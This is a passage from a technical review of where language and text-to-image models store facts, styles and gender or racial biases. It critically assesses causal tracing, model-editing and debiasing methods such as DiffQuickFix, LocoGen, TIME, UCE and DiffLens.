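| One short sentence | −0.025 | +0.725 |

If the heads tracked length, the first column would be strongly negative throughout. For the short sentences, length explained about 1% of the variation in the score.

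Prompt style alone accounted for 64% of the variation, more than any other factor. Scores did not consistently rise or fall with length. They were high for the shortest style (about 10 tokens) and for step-by-step reasoning (about 384), but low for detailed explanations (about 165).

The results in the second column could mean that the bias heads respond to prejudice, or only that they respond to group names. The automatic labeller marks a response as unfair only if it mentions one of the groups, and most short refusals mention neither. The unfair label matched the presence of a group name in 59 of the 60 short answers. A head that responds to the words "men" and "women" would therefore score as well as one that responds to prejudice.

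With the heads switched off, the unfairness rate rose from 76.2% to 77.5% in Qwen and from 70.8% to 79.5% in Llama. Because DiffHeads leaves part of its formula undefined, Alam also tried a second interpretation, which selects mostly different heads. Switching these off appeared to reduce unfairness in Llama by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the responses were then too garbled or unclear to classify, so Alam excluded the result.

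Ten random sets of heads, drawn from the same layers, gave rates from 64.1% to 100% in Qwen, so a study that compares its chosen heads with a single random set could get almost any result. Turning off the opposite selection, heads that rank highly only for fair responses, did have a consistent effect. In Qwen 8 answers and in Llama 13 changed from declining to picking a group, and none changed the other way. The experiment could therefore detect an effect of this size, and the effect it detected was on refusal.

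A ranking of heads may reflect the prompt unless the biased and unbiased responses share the same one. Researchers also need to compare the selected heads with many random sets from the same layers, and check the output for broken text before counting a lower bias score as progress. As the length map illustrates, a strong correlation with a rival explanation shows that a ranking is ambiguous, but finding out whether that explanation is right requires an intervention.

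The audit does not rule out social bias in attention heads. It used fewer questions than the original (60 against 2,516), compressed versions of two mid-sized models, and a rule-based labeller that agreed with one human annotator on 87% of responses. Alam ran the test with new instructions on only one model. Methods that compare sentences differing in one word avoid the problem of response length, but they have a related weakness, because the biased condition is nearly the same as the presence of that word.

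### Can a skew have one location?

A single fact links one subject to one object, so it could in principle sit in one place. A gender skew covers hundreds of occupations, and the regression used for LLaMA shows that it has several parts. One is the general lean towards "he", which requires no information about the occupation and could come from a component that acts on every prompt. Another is the stereotype, which depends on the occupation. The two scores and the constant together explained only 49% of the variation in LLaMA 7B. Some of the rest must be noise from the wording of the prompts, but some probably reflects what the model learned about each occupation separately.

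If stereotypes about nurses and mechanics were stored in the same weights, correcting the stereotypes about some occupations should also correct those about others. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested this with MEMIT, which changes the output for particular keys. On professions outside the training set, it lowered the stereotype coefficient only from 0.235 to 0.209. Cai and colleagues saw more transfer. In GPT-J, the gap fell by 68% for the occupations they edited and by 37% for ten others they left out. This transfer does not necessarily mean the storage is shared, because a least-squares edit also affects inputs that resemble the edited ones.

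DAMA carried over almost completely to new professions, which suggests that professions share something in the later layers. But the word "boy" shares it too. Most likely, the model works out the gender associated with each word at that word's own tokens, and later layers turn any such signal into a pronoun. The later layers would then be a single location for expressing gender, but each occupation would still have its own stereotype.

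The other tests also suggest that the bias is not in one location. After DAMA, the pronoun skew was close to zero, but 78% of the gap remained on WinoBias, which also concerns occupations and pronouns. The location of the skew may also vary by language. Gamboa and colleagues found that English and Chinese seem to share more bias neurons than English and Filipino do. An edit that balances "he" and "she" after English job titles may therefore leave the same stereotype in place when the model resolves a pronoun or answers in Filipino.

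## Where do image models hold objects, styles and facts?

A text-to-image model could store the association between Van Gogh's name and swirling brushstrokes in its text encoder or in the network that generates the image. In 2023, Basu and colleagues adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to search both.

### Tracing an image

As with language models, the procedure compares three runs. In the clean run, the model draws an image for a caption such as "airplane in the style of van gogh". In the corrupted run, random noise on the word embeddings of "van gogh" makes the style disappear. The third run keeps the noise but restores one layer's output from the clean run at every denoising step. The researchers tested all 70 of the U-Net's layers this way, one at a time.

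An image has no equivalent of the probability of "Seattle", so the researchers used CLIP-Score. CLIP learned during training to match images with captions, and CLIP-Score is the similarity it computes for a given pair. For a caption c, the effect of restoring layer a is

$$\big|\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_a, c) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\big|,$$

where x_a is the image from the restored run. The corrupted image is the same for every layer, so they compared layers by the first term alone. They called a layer causal if its score passed a threshold, which they set separately for each attribute. To choose it, people judged whether restored images matched their captions, using ten captions per attribute. The line between causal and non-causal layers therefore depends on a small number of human judgements.

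The main test used 168 captions about objects in various places, 560 about artistic styles, 560 about colours and 56 about animals' actions. It left out viewpoints and numbers of objects because the unaltered model often got these wrong.

Causal layers appeared throughout the U-Net, most densely in its second half, which builds the image back up to full resolution. The causal layers also differed between attributes.

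| Attribute | A layer that restored it |
|---|---|
| Style | First self-attention layer |
| Objects | A convolutional block in the first half |
| Colour | A feed-forward layer in the first half |
| Action | The cross-attention layer in the middle |

Apart from the one for actions, cross-attention layers were mostly not causal. This surprised the researchers, since the U-Net reads the prompt through cross-attention.

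Redundancy may explain much of this result. All 16 cross-attention layers receive the same text vectors. When only one layer is restored, the other 15 still receive a damaged name, so a layer can contribute to the image in normal use and still fail this test.

The convolutional and self-attention layers have an advantage because they process the image in progress, which gradually comes to contain the requested object in the clean run. Restoring one of these layers at every step can therefore copy part of the picture into the damaged run. In an experiment that supports this reading, Basu and colleagues replaced the whole caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after a certain convolutional block, then restored only that block. The right objects still appeared in the examples they show. The block's clean output evidently carried enough of the picture to make the text unnecessary,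 but this doesn't identify which weights first linked the word to the object.

### One state in the text encoder

In the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, by contrast, tracing found only one causal state, the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. This state was the same for all four attributes. The encoder is a CLIP model with 12 blocks, each containing a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Tracing gave the same result in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

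Basu and colleagues tested whether this layer was also the right place to edit. Their method, DiffQuickFix, removes Van Gogh's style, for example, by making the layer's output matrix respond to his name as it would to a generic painting. They also applied the update to each of the other 11 self-attention layers.

Editing the first layer (layer 0) lowered the similarity between the images and the concept the edit was meant to remove, averaged over objects, styles and facts. Edits to layers 1 to 11 left the similarity high, and the images looked much like those of the unedited model.

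One of the five updated facts was the identity of the US president. The unedited model drew Donald Trump, but the president in 2023 was Joe Biden.

| Caption compared with the images | CLIP-Score before | CLIP-Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump as president | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Joe Biden as president | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The edit reversed the order of the two captions. The correction has been out of date since January 2025. The method also removed the styles of 50 artists at once, lowering the images' average similarity to the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. Single edits hardly changed the scores for other artists and objects.

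This is better evidence for the localisation assumption than a successful edit alone, because the researchers used tracing to choose a layer, made the same kind of edit in other layers for comparison, and found that it worked only in the chosen one. However, the result has another possible explanation.

### Storage or a repaired input

The first self-attention layer has only the word embeddings to work with. Leaving out constant terms and the division into heads, its output at token t is

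$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, W_{\text{out}} W_V\, x_j,$$

where x_j is the normalised embedding of token j and a_tj is the attention that token t pays to it. At "gogh", the clean output is therefore a weighted mix of the embeddings up to that point, after two matrix multiplications. Restoring it puts back information about the name almost immediately after the noise has removed it. As with restoring the embeddings of "The Space Needle" in a language model, the recovery is then no evidence of storage.

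Restoring the same token in later layers fails because the tokens after it have already taken in the damaged version. In CLIP's text encoder, each token can use information only from the tokens before it. If the subject's last token is repaired at the start, the tokens after it can still pick up the name in the remaining 11 blocks. The U-Net receives those tokens' vectors too, including the one at the end of the text, which *Magnet* (2024) suggests tends to combine information from all the important words in the prompt.

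*How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) traced a CLIP text encoder on a task where the crucial word was a negation. The effect at that word's position dropped sharply at layer 4 and kept falling until the last layer. A negation doesn't name a subject with attributes to store, so an early effect at the changed word may simply be typical of this kind of encoder. However, this result only loosely matches that of Basu's team, because the effect lasted for several layers and they found only one causal state.

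The same timing could explain the editing results. By layer 6, the running total at "gogh" already contains the artist's name, and attention has already passed it to later tokens. Changing that layer's output to what it would be for "painting" does not remove the name. Unlike ROME, DiffQuickFix does not optimise the new value to suit the rest of the network, so a poor fit could also explain why the edits to layers 1 to 11 failed, as in Wang and Veitch's experiment with attention heads.

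Knowledge of what things look like also remained in the U-Net. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the Eiffel Tower still appeared in images of Parisian scenery. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits do not remove concepts from the U-Net. At most, then, the edited layer stores a link between a name and a meaning, and the U-Net turns that meaning into a picture.

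These findings can be reconciled with the lack of a link between tracing results and editing success in language models. Hase and colleagues compared different facts at the same layer, whereas the DiffQuickFix test compared layers, averaging over many concepts. The choice of layer mattered in GPT-J too, where edits to the last layer failed. In both models, an edit works only if the rest of the network can still pass on its effect. Tracing also could not have predicted which concepts would be easier to edit, because every attribute in the text encoder had the same causal state.

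### The single state disappears

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer models. They found no single causal state in the text encoders of SD-XL or DeepFloyd. In the U-Nets, only about 5% of SD-XL's layers were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strongly causal layers.

They conclude that a single state appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. SD-XL combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, in which each token can attend to the words on both sides of it. The repaired-input explanation is untested, but it fits both cases. Restoring a state in one of SD-XL's encoders would leave the other damaged, and in T5 the damage can spread from the subject to every other token in the first layer.

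LocoGen was developed because tracing had failed on these models, and it adds no noise. The model receives a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but a few neighbouring cross-attention layers receive the text vectors for "a painting" instead. If the style disappears, those layers control it. For objects and styles, the window of layers selected is the one that most reduces the image's similarity to the original prompt. For facts, it is the one that most increases similarity to the corrected prompt. A model with M cross-attention layers has M − m + 1 possible windows of m layers, and LocoGen uses the smallest m that works.

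Basu and colleagues say this measures the layers' direct effect on the image, whereas tracing measures an indirect effect. Vig and colleagues, in their earlier work on gender bias, used the terms differently and would call this an indirect effect, because the prompt stays the same while one part of the model receives what it would have received from another prompt. The more useful distinction is that tracing tests whether restoring a layer is enough to bring an attribute back, while LocoGen tests whether the attribute survives when a few layers receive a prompt that omits it.

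The table gives the first layer of each controlling window. The paper is inconsistent about the size of some windows, so the table shows both figures for those.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts | Window size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 or 5 |
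| DeepFloyd | 22 | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | Varies with the prompt | 6 (British monarch), 12 (US president) | 3 |

OpenJourney is Stable Diffusion trained further on images from Midjourney, another image generator. Its controlling layers are the same as Stable Diffusion's, which the researchers attribute to the shared architecture, but inherited weights would explain this equally well. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers depend on the prompt and differ between two artists or two heads of state, so a category such as "style" has no fixed location.

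The controlling layers are not always enough to remove an attribute completely. Five people rated pairs of images from the other four models on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change). The paper reports a success rate of 92.58%, but this counts every rating above 1.

| Attribute | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.3% | 37.5% |
| Objects | 92.2% | 62.2% |
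| Facts | 100% | 86.7% |

So in many of the style images, the artist's style was weaker but still visible. Other cross-attention layers still received the full prompt and could have produced the style that remained.

Written words in an image may also depend on only a few layers. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that patching selected cross-attention layers changed the words while leaving most of the rest of the image intact.

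LocoGen searches only cross-attention layers, so its results do not contradict the 2023 traces, which found causal layers of other kinds. It identifies where information about an attribute enters the image, but later layers may still determine most of the attribute's appearance.

### Where LocoEdit succeeds and fails

LocoEdit, which edits only the controlling layers, worked in OpenJourney, SD-XL and both versions of Stable Diffusion. Style edits had the largest effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, while factual updates worked about equally well in all four.

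Basu and colleagues compared LocoEdit with DiffQuickFix and two fine-tuning methods in Stable Diffusion 1.5. LocoEdit performed about as well as the other methods on styles and slightly worse on objects. When editing trademarked characters, it often changed only their recognisable features. It did better on facts than DiffQuickFix, the only other method that updates them. DiffQuickFix also failed on some facts in Stable Diffusion 2.1, although tracing finds a single causal state there too.

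LocoEdit did little damage to the model's output on ordinary prompts. On 320 captions about common objects in various places, the model's CLIP-Score, on a 100-point scale, was 30.04 before editing, 29.99 after style edits and 29.40 after object edits.

In DeepFloyd, the edits produced meaningless images even though LocoGen had found controlling layers. The researchers suspect that the cause is T5, the model's text encoder. LocoEdit changes the response to the subject's last token, which in CLIP carries information about the whole name. In T5, the words after the name also carry information about it, so changing one token is not enough. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* notes that DeepFloyd's keys and values also combine text with image information. This may also hinder an edit based on text alone. DeepFloyd's result is the opposite of GPT-J's, where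 edits worked at layers in which tracing had found little.

The evidence that the controlling layers are the best ones to edit is limited. Basu and colleagues show examples in which LocoEdit updated an object or fact correctly but editing every cross-attention layer did not. Editing every layer is a much larger change, so a fairer test would make the same edit in other windows of the same size, as the 2023 study did with single layers.

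Researchers have also looked for individual neurons behind artistic styles in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ranked the neurons, here the outputs of the key and value matrices, by how much they differed between prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off the top 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons weakened the style, but switching off more also made the images worse, perhaps because the same neurons carry other visual information.

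More recent methods for erasing concepts intervene in very different places. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists several. ConceptPrune removes individual weights from the second matrix of feed-forward layers, NeurErase switches off neurons in the value matrices of cross-attention, and RAZOR updates selected parts of the text encoder. SDErasure instead selects among denoising steps. If more than one of these approaches can remove the same concept, removing it at one site does not show that it is stored only there.

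### Ranking the blocks of a diffusion transformer

Among diffusion transformers, PixArt-α still receives the prompt through cross-attention. *SHIFT* (2026) describes two kinds of block in FLUX. Double-stream blocks keep text and image vectors in separate streams that interact through joint attention, while single-stream blocks join them and process them with shared weights. The text vectors in FLUX therefore change from block to block, unlike those in Stable Diffusion.

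Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, rank blocks by how much a word contributes to the image through attention. For text token j and image token i, the contribution in one block is

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\|\sum_{h} a^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_O\Big\|,$$

where, for each attention head h, a is the attention that the image token pays to the word, v is the word's attention value vector and W_O is the output matrix. The score is high if the image attends strongly to the word and receives a large vector from it. The researchers average the scores for the words that name a concept over the image, several prompts and several random starting points. They then select the blocks with the highest scores.

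To check the ranking, they generate the image again but give the selected blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert". In PixArt-α, they replace the input to cross-attention. In FLUX, they run the model on both prompts and copy the neutral prompt's text vectors into the selected blocks.

The number of blocks Zarei and colleagues had to change depended on the model and the concept. Changing two of FLUX's 57 blocks was enough to noticeably weaken copyrighted characters, while animals depended on more blocks. In PixArt-α, changing four of its 28 blocks removed the style of about 80% of artists, but removing Picasso's style required changing six to eight and Van Gogh's about 12. They suggest that abstract styles depend on fewer blocks than detailed ones, but they based this on a language model's assessment of the groups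 of artists and on selected examples.

The highest-ranked blocks are useful, but not always the best ones. For styles in PixArt-α, the researchers compared the six highest-ranked blocks with the best six consecutive blocks, which they found by trying every run of six.

| Blocks given a neutral prompt | Fall in CLIP-Score | Fall in style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Six highest-ranked | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |
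| Best run of six | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |

The ranking achieved about 85% of the effect of the exhaustive search and was about 28 times faster. But the score is not compared with a neutral word's score, so a block that passes on every word strongly will also rank highly for Van Gogh. The score also measures only what the text contributes through attention, so it cannot detect an association in a feed-forward layer.

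A block may also be important because it does general work that every prompt needs. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that slightly disturbing the first block of a multimodal diffusion transformer left the images plausible but no longer faithful to the prompt, and later blocks could not correct this. The study concludes that the first block prepares the text for the rest of the network. Damaging this block would therefore affect nearly every concept, even if the block stored none of them.

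### Training only the selected blocks

Zarei and colleagues also tested, on PixArt-α only, whether their ranking could improve fine-tuning. To remove the styles of 30 artists, they trained the five highest-ranked blocks to treat each artist's name as "a painting". This removed the styles about as well as training the whole model and did less damage to other artists' styles and to general image quality. It was also 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory. In a second task, they taught the model a new subject, such as a particular dog, from a few photographs. Training the nine highest-ranked blocks gave better results than training all 28 on every measure they used.

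These advantages may come from training fewer weights, whichever blocks they are in. Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that restricting an update to one layer reduces overfitting. Training five randomly chosen blocks in the same way would test whether the ranking itself helps. When Lee and colleagues made such a comparison in language models with planted information, the weights that held the information had no clear advantage over other weights. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of models with known storage locations makes their results hard to verify.

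Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, used a similar contribution score on models that first draw an image at very low resolution, then add detail at successively larger scales. They scored each combination of layer, scale and image position. They then fine-tuned the model Infinity to stop producing nudity, restricting the update in different ways. The table gives the number of nudity detections over 4,703 prompts and the FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real photographs (lower is better).

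| Update restricted to | Nudity detections | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 211 | 29.32 |
| Whole model updated | 82 | 30.14 |
| Selected layers | 96 | 33.21 |
| Selected scales | 159 | 48.24 |
| Selected layers and scales | 87 | 31.87 |
| Selected layers, scales and positions | 75 | 29.90 |

Choosing layers alone gave worse results on both measures than training the whole model. Only choosing layers, scales and positions together did better. Jiang and colleagues conclude that concepts "do not reside in a single neural layer". But the model applies the same layers at every scale and position, so scales and positions are not parts of the weights. The advantage therefore comes partly from choosing when and where in the image to intervene, and cannot show which weights contain the concept.

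## Where do image models choose what a prompt does not specify?

The searches for Van Gogh's style and the Eiffel Tower concerned things named in the prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" does not specify gender, but the model still has to draw somebody. The gender it depicts can differ from one image to the next because each image starts from different random noise.

For a prompt c, the share of images that show a woman is

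$$F(c) = \Pr_z\big[\,G(c,z)\ \text{shows a woman}\,\big],$$

where z is the random noise and G is the whole process that turns text and noise into an image. The noise determines which images show women, while the prompt and the model determine how many do. A stereotype concerns only how many.

If replacing "CEO" with "nurse" changes the share of men, the difference must enter through the text, because nothing else has changed. Gandikota and colleagues found that adding one word can also change the share: Stable Diffusion generated men in 50% of images for "person" but 88% for "successful person". It generated men in 48% of images for "a black person" and 96% for "a native american person", so an edit that balances race can skew the gender ratio.

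### Nothing in the prompt to corrupt

Causal tracing adds noise to the words that specify an attribute, such as "van gogh" in a caption about his style, but no word in "a photo of a doctor" specifies gender. Adding noise to "doctor" removes the doctor along with any default gender, and restoring a state brings both back together. LocoGen has a similar problem because it gives a few layers a prompt that omits the attribute, and "a photo of a doctor" already omits gender.

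Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* that stating an attribute hides the mechanism a model uses when the prompt leaves it open. On this view, comparing "a doctor" with "a female doctor" would hide how the model chooses a gender when given only "a doctor".

A proportion is also harder to measure than a style, because one image can show whether Van Gogh's style is present, but estimating a proportion requires many. Near an even split, the standard error of a share measured on n images is 50/√n percentage points. Orgad's team tested each profession on 120 images, which gives an error of about 4.6 points. Gandikota's team used 250 per profession. Testing the 70 layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net one at a time, with 250 images per layer, would take 17,500 images for one profession. The number of images required may help explain why most studies chose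 a site to edit in advance instead of searching for one.

### Editing the cross-attention matrices

Orgad and colleagues tested TIME, their cross-attention edit, on 104 implicit assumptions, using a separate copy of the model for each. For example, after an edit that made dogs green, the model should also draw green puppies but not green cats.

CLIP classified each image as matching the old or the new description. The new attribute appeared in 88.1% of images for the edited prompts, up from 10.5%, and in 69.0% of images for related prompts. However, the share of correct images for neighbouring objects fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. Standard measures of image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed, so they did not reflect this drop.

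TIME worked best for attributes that the unedited model could already generate when the prompt stated them (correlation 0.73). This suggests that the edit redirects a word towards an attribute the model can already generate.

For gender, the edit moves "a CEO" towards "a female CEO". Orgad and colleagues adjusted the edit's strength for each of 35 professions until a validation prompt gave a roughly even split. On other prompts, the average bias score fell from 0.57 to 0.28, where 0 is an even split and 1 is a single gender. The share of women rose from 2.4% to 49.6% for farmers, but overshot for lawyers, rising from 28.8% to 61.6%. Prompts that stated a gender still mostly produced that gender. After edits towards men, for example, prompts for a female member of the profession produced women in 99.7% of images.

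The edits also affected other professions. Making software developers female more often also made CEOs female more often, and the effect was generally stronger between professions with the same stereotypical gender. When Orgad and colleagues edited all the professions in one model, using the same strength for each, the score fell only to 0.48.

UCE aims to prevent this interference by protecting professions once they are balanced. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues on 35 professions, the average score was as follows:

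| Method | Average gender bias |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.67 |
| TIME | 0.44 |
| TIME with a list of preserved concepts | 0.31 |
| UCE | 0.22 |

UCE and TIME edit the same matrices, but more than half of UCE's advantage comes from the preservation list. The score was 0.27 when the same model was also edited to erase artists' styles and moderate nudity. Gandikota and colleagues judged racial balance only by looking at examples because they considered automatic race classification too unreliable.

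### Changing the word before the image model reads it

An editor can also change the text vectors that the image network receives, without changing the network itself. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) does this at the earliest possible point, by editing the embedding of a single token.

They first checked whether token embeddings contain information about colour. They asked ChatGPT for 100 objects that are usually red and 100 that are usually yellow, then trained a classifier to predict the colour from CLIP's token embeddings. The classifier was right for 90% of held-out objects. This is evidence of representational localisation, but it does not show that the image model uses this information when it colours a lemon.

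EmbEdit changes only the chosen word's embedding, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To make the model draw bears as polar bears, it adjusts the vector for "bear" until the text encoder's final output resembles its output for "polar bear". On the same 104 assumptions, EmbEdit produced the new attribute in 93.2% of images for the edited prompt and 82.7% for related prompts. TIME scored 87.2% and 69.9% in the EmbEdit paper's tests.

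They also compared the two methods on six professions. The table gives the percentage of images that show women.

| Profession | Unedited | TIME | EmbEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairdresser | 77.1 | 47.5 | 49.3 |
| CEO | 5.6 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| Teacher | 80.6 | 24.2 | 57.6 |
| Lawyer | 29.9 | 59.2 | 55.8 |
| Housekeeper | 97.2 | 86.7 | 43.8 |
| Farmer | 3.5 | 48.4 | 55.6 |

The average bias score fell from 0.598 to 0.308 with TIME and to 0.121 with EmbEdit. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since He et al. set EmbEdit's strength by hand for each profession, and their TIME edit left housekeepers 86.7% female, whereas Orgad et al. had reached 56.0% with the same method. An automatic version of EmbEdit, which tried to place each profession equally far from its male and female forms, did no better than the hand-tuned version.

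A prompt without the edited token produces exactly the same image as before, but an edit can also affect other phrases that contain that token. Editing "ice cream" to mean strawberry ice cream changed the embeddings of both "ice" and "cream", and a bucket of ice then came out red. The share of correct images for neighbouring objects fell from 88.6% to 77.1%, presumably because some of those prompts shared a token with the edited object.

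*LightFair* (2025) attributes part of the bias to the text encoder as a whole. CLIP represents texts and images in a shared space, so one can measure whether the vector for "CEO" is closer to images of male or female CEOs. Across 80 occupations, a larger difference between the two distances was associated with a stronger gender bias in the generated images.

The study then compared this difference in the text vectors with the same difference in the generated images, for six occupations. The difference was larger in the images, and the paper concludes that the text encoder introduces bias and the denoising network amplifies it. But the two differences are hard to compare, because each image vector is an average over many images and the text vector is not. If 95% of the CEO images show men, averaging alone will put their vector close to the average for male CEOs.

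To reduce the bias, *LightFair* fine-tunes the text encoder until each profession is equally far from the image centres of the different groups. The original encoder guides the first quarter of denoising, and the fine-tuned one guides the rest. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, measured gender imbalance fell from 0.73 to 0.30, and racial imbalance from 0.54 to 0.18. Gender imbalance fell less on prompts that did not follow the paper's template, from 0.61 to 0.48.

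The paper also tested UCE on Stable Diffusion 2.1. After the edit, gender imbalance rose from 0.85 to 0.90, while racial imbalance fell from 0.63 to 0.50. Editing cross-attention therefore does not reliably reduce gender bias in every version of the model. The prompt's wording might also matter, because these prompts added "a person" after the occupation. In CLIP's encoder, those later tokens also carry information about the occupation, and an edit to the occupation's own vector may not cover them.

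### Gender features in the denoising network

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, intervened in the bottleneck of the U-Net, the layer where the image is most compressed. They chose this layer to match earlier methods that also intervened there, rather than by searching for it.

Their method, DiffLens, has three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, rewrites the bottleneck's activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once.
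2. A small classifier estimates the gender of the person from these features. An attribution score like the one used to find knowledge neurons then picks out the features that influence the estimate most.
3. The method strengthens or weakens those features while the model generates an image.

Bias here is the Fairness Discrepancy (FD), the distance between the measured proportions and the desired ones. For two groups, where one has share p, it is

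$$\mathrm{FD} = \sqrt{(p-0.5)^2 + (0.5-p)^2} = \sqrt{2}\,|p - 0.5|.$$

DiffLens lowered the average gender score across four occupations in Stable Diffusion from 0.564 to 0.046. For a single prompt, this would be a change from about 90:10 to 53:47. The age score fell from 0.752 to 0.049, but the race score fell only from 0.558 to 0.401. Another method that steers the same bottleneck reached 0.175 for race, so DiffLens's weak result on race is due more to how it intervened than to where it intervened.

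Shi and colleagues also tested P2, a model that was trained on photographs of celebrities and takes no prompt. It generated about seven women for every three men, so a model can acquire a gender skew without a text encoder or cross-attention. This skew is general, like LLaMA's skew towards "he", and is not tied to a profession. Stable Diffusion could have both a general skew and separate stereotypes about doctors and nurses.

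Some of the selected features controlled short hair or a moustache. One controlled a side pose and influenced both gender and age, because it often appeared in images of older men. The method selects features for their effect on apparent gender, whether or not the model produces too many men, so the features show where the network builds a male or female appearance, but not what makes its images of CEOs mostly male.

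### Searching for the layer that chooses

Zaleska's team first looked for where to intervene. They generated images from a prompt that left the attribute open, such as "a photo of a person", and saved the activations of every layer at each denoising step. An automatic classifier labelled the finished images, for example as male or female. For each layer and step, they trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activations, averaged over the image. They selected the layers with the most accurate probes.

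In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Zaleska and colleagues found that probes worked better after self-attention than after cross-attention. For gender, they selected four self-attention layers, one in the middle of the U-Net and three early in its second half. They conclude that the choice starts in the random noise. Self-attention then combines separate cues, such as hair in one region and lipstick in another, into a consistent person.

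This is plausible for the choice made in a single image, but the probe cannot explain the proportion across images, because it detects only what differs between images from the same prompt. If the word "CEO" pushes every image towards men, the probe cannot detect that push. This limitation particularly affects cross-attention, whose output is a weighted average of value vectors from the text. These vectors are the same for every image from one prompt and only the weights can vary, so cross-attention could set the overall proportion and still give poor probe results.

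The team next used each probe to define a steering direction, which they added to the layer's activations. They also compared fine-tuning in self-attention and cross-attention layers. The table gives the FD, where lower is better. Scores are not directly comparable across attributes, because the attributes have two, three and four groups.

| Change | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
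| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

The steering results clearly favour self-attention, but the steering direction comes from the probe, so a layer with a poor probe also receives a poor direction. Wang and Veitch found the same problem in language models, where a better-optimised edit removed most of the apparent advantage of the selected attention heads. Fine-tuning does not depend on the probe's direction, and with it self-attention did better only for gender. For age, fine-tuning self-attention left the model slightly more biased than before. The localisation assumption is about weights, so the fine-tuning results are more relevant, and they do not point to a single site.

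The steering method also imposes the balance from outside the model. For each batch of images, it picks a group at random, with equal probability, and steers the whole batch toward that group. This requires a layer that can be used to control gender, which need not be the layer that caused the imbalance.

To test whether unstated choices work differently from stated ones, Zaleska and colleagues trained probes to distinguish activations from prompts that specify an attribute and prompts that leave it open. Accuracy on new images ranged from 57% for "a sad person" to 89% for "a younger person", against 50% for guessing. They take this as evidence of distinct mechanisms. However, adding a word to the prompt changes the text vectors, so the activations should differ somewhat even if the mechanism is the same. Steering directions learned from explicit prompts also reduced gender bias about as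 well as those learned from open prompts, with scores of 0.087 and 0.089, which suggests considerable overlap.

The choice of layers did matter for the balance between control and image quality. For "a photo of the USA president", the larger model SDXL usually drew Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Zaleska's team steered 100 images towards Obama:

| Self-attention layers steered | Successful | Similarity to original images |
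|---|---|---|
| 20 best of 70 | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The selected layers were better than random ones, but random layers were enough in about half the cases. The comparison used only one random set, and Alam's audit of language models showed how much random sets can differ.

Searching for the site to steer did not consistently give better results than fixing it in advance. With the settings of the paper's main comparison, steering the selected self-attention layers gave scores of 0.087 for gender, 0.133 for age and 0.266 for race. DiffLens, which uses a fixed site, did better on gender and age but worse on race.

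### Peaks in diffusion transformers

FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 have neither a U-Net bottleneck nor separate cross-attention, so the earlier sites do not carry over. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, searched these models by patching whole transformer blocks. They ran the model on two prompts with the same starting noise, copied the output of one block from the second run into the first, and compared the resulting image with the second prompt's image. They scored each block by

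$$1 - \mathrm{LPIPS},$$

where LPIPS measures how different two images look. A high score means that changing this one block brings the image close to the one from the other prompt.

The influence was concentrated in a few blocks, which Chen's team calls semantic binding hubs. In the team's account, early hubs set up the structure of the image, middle hubs take stereotyped concepts from the text, and late hubs spread these concepts across the image through attention between its regions.

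Both runs use the same noise, so the score measures how a difference in wording affects the image. It does not test how the model uses the noise to choose an attribute the prompt does not specify. LPIPS responds to pose and background as well as gender, so a block that sets the layout of every image could score highly without containing any stereotype. That would fit the description of the early hubs.

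FairFlow learns a direction for each attribute and adds it at the hubs during part of generation. Chen and colleagues report that this reduces gender and racial bias in both models while preserving image quality. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so we cannot conclude from its success that the hubs' weights store the bias or would be the best ones to edit.

### The same weights, a different amount of bias

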